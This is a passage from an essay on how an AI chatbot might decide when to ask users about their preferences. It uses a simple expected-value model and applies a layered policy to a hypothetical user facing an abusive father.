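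Asking a user what she wants before replying burdens her, so a chatbot should ask only when the expected benefit is greater than the burden. Suppose the right reply is worth 1 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question reduces that value by *c*. If the chatbot guesses right with probability *p*, guessing is worth *p* on average and asking is worth 1 − *c*, provided she knows what she wants. Asking is therefore better whenever *c* is less than 1 − *p*. If knowing her group raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.55, this threshold falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, so group knowledge rarely changes whether the chatbot should ask. Where nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with basic kindness, *p* is close to 1 and the chatbot should provide it without asking.

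Wrong guesses can also do harm. If the wrong reply makes a user worse off by 2, asking is better whenever *c* is less than 3 × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.55, that limit is 1.35, which is more than the right reply is worth. So even an unwelcome question is probably better for Mina than a confident guess.

The policies work better together than alone. A developer could have the AI start with the same brief kindness for everyone, ask users what they want when their wishes are likely to differ, remember the answer if the user agrees, and use knowledge of the user's community only for the details. Somebody still has to set the limits that no user or group can remove. The authority account is most persuasive here, because these limits bind everyone and reasonable people disagree about them. A representative panel could debate, for example, whether a chatbot should ever advise an adult to break with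 her parents or only help her think the decision through.

Under such a policy, the chatbot would tell Mina that her father has no right to hit her and ask whether she is safe tonight. It would then ask which family ties she wants to keep, since she may want to stop the visits without losing her mother or her place at family weddings. If so, it could suggest ways to avoid her father that her relatives might accept, such as meeting her mother elsewhere. Some people in her community would still think the reply disrespectful to her father, and a user who only wanted permission to leave might find it too cautious.
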